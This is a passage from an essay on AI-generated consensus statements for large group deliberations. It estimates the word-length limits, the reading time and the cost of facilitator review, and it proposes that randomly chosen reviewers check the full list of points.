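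Length limits any such rule. The proposal's clauses are 10–25 tokens long, or roughly 8–19 words, so a statement of about 126 words, like the Habermas Machine's, has room for between 7 and 16 of them. If 5,000 people produced 100 distinct points and each point received 20 words, the text would run to 2,000 words. At 240 words a minute, the participants would need nearly 700 hours in total to read it. Many wouldn't finish, and they might miss a rare point on the fourth page just as they would if the model had dropped it.

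Checking also takes time. Zaghouani estimates that computing for 5,000 participants would cost only about $80, but facilitators would need four hours for their review, and more than 24 hours for 50,000 participants. A group could keep the main statement short and attach the full list of points, each linked to its sources. To make sure the list gets read, the randomly chosen reviewers could read all of it and say which points belong in the short text. Fifty reviewers would need about seven hours in total to read it.
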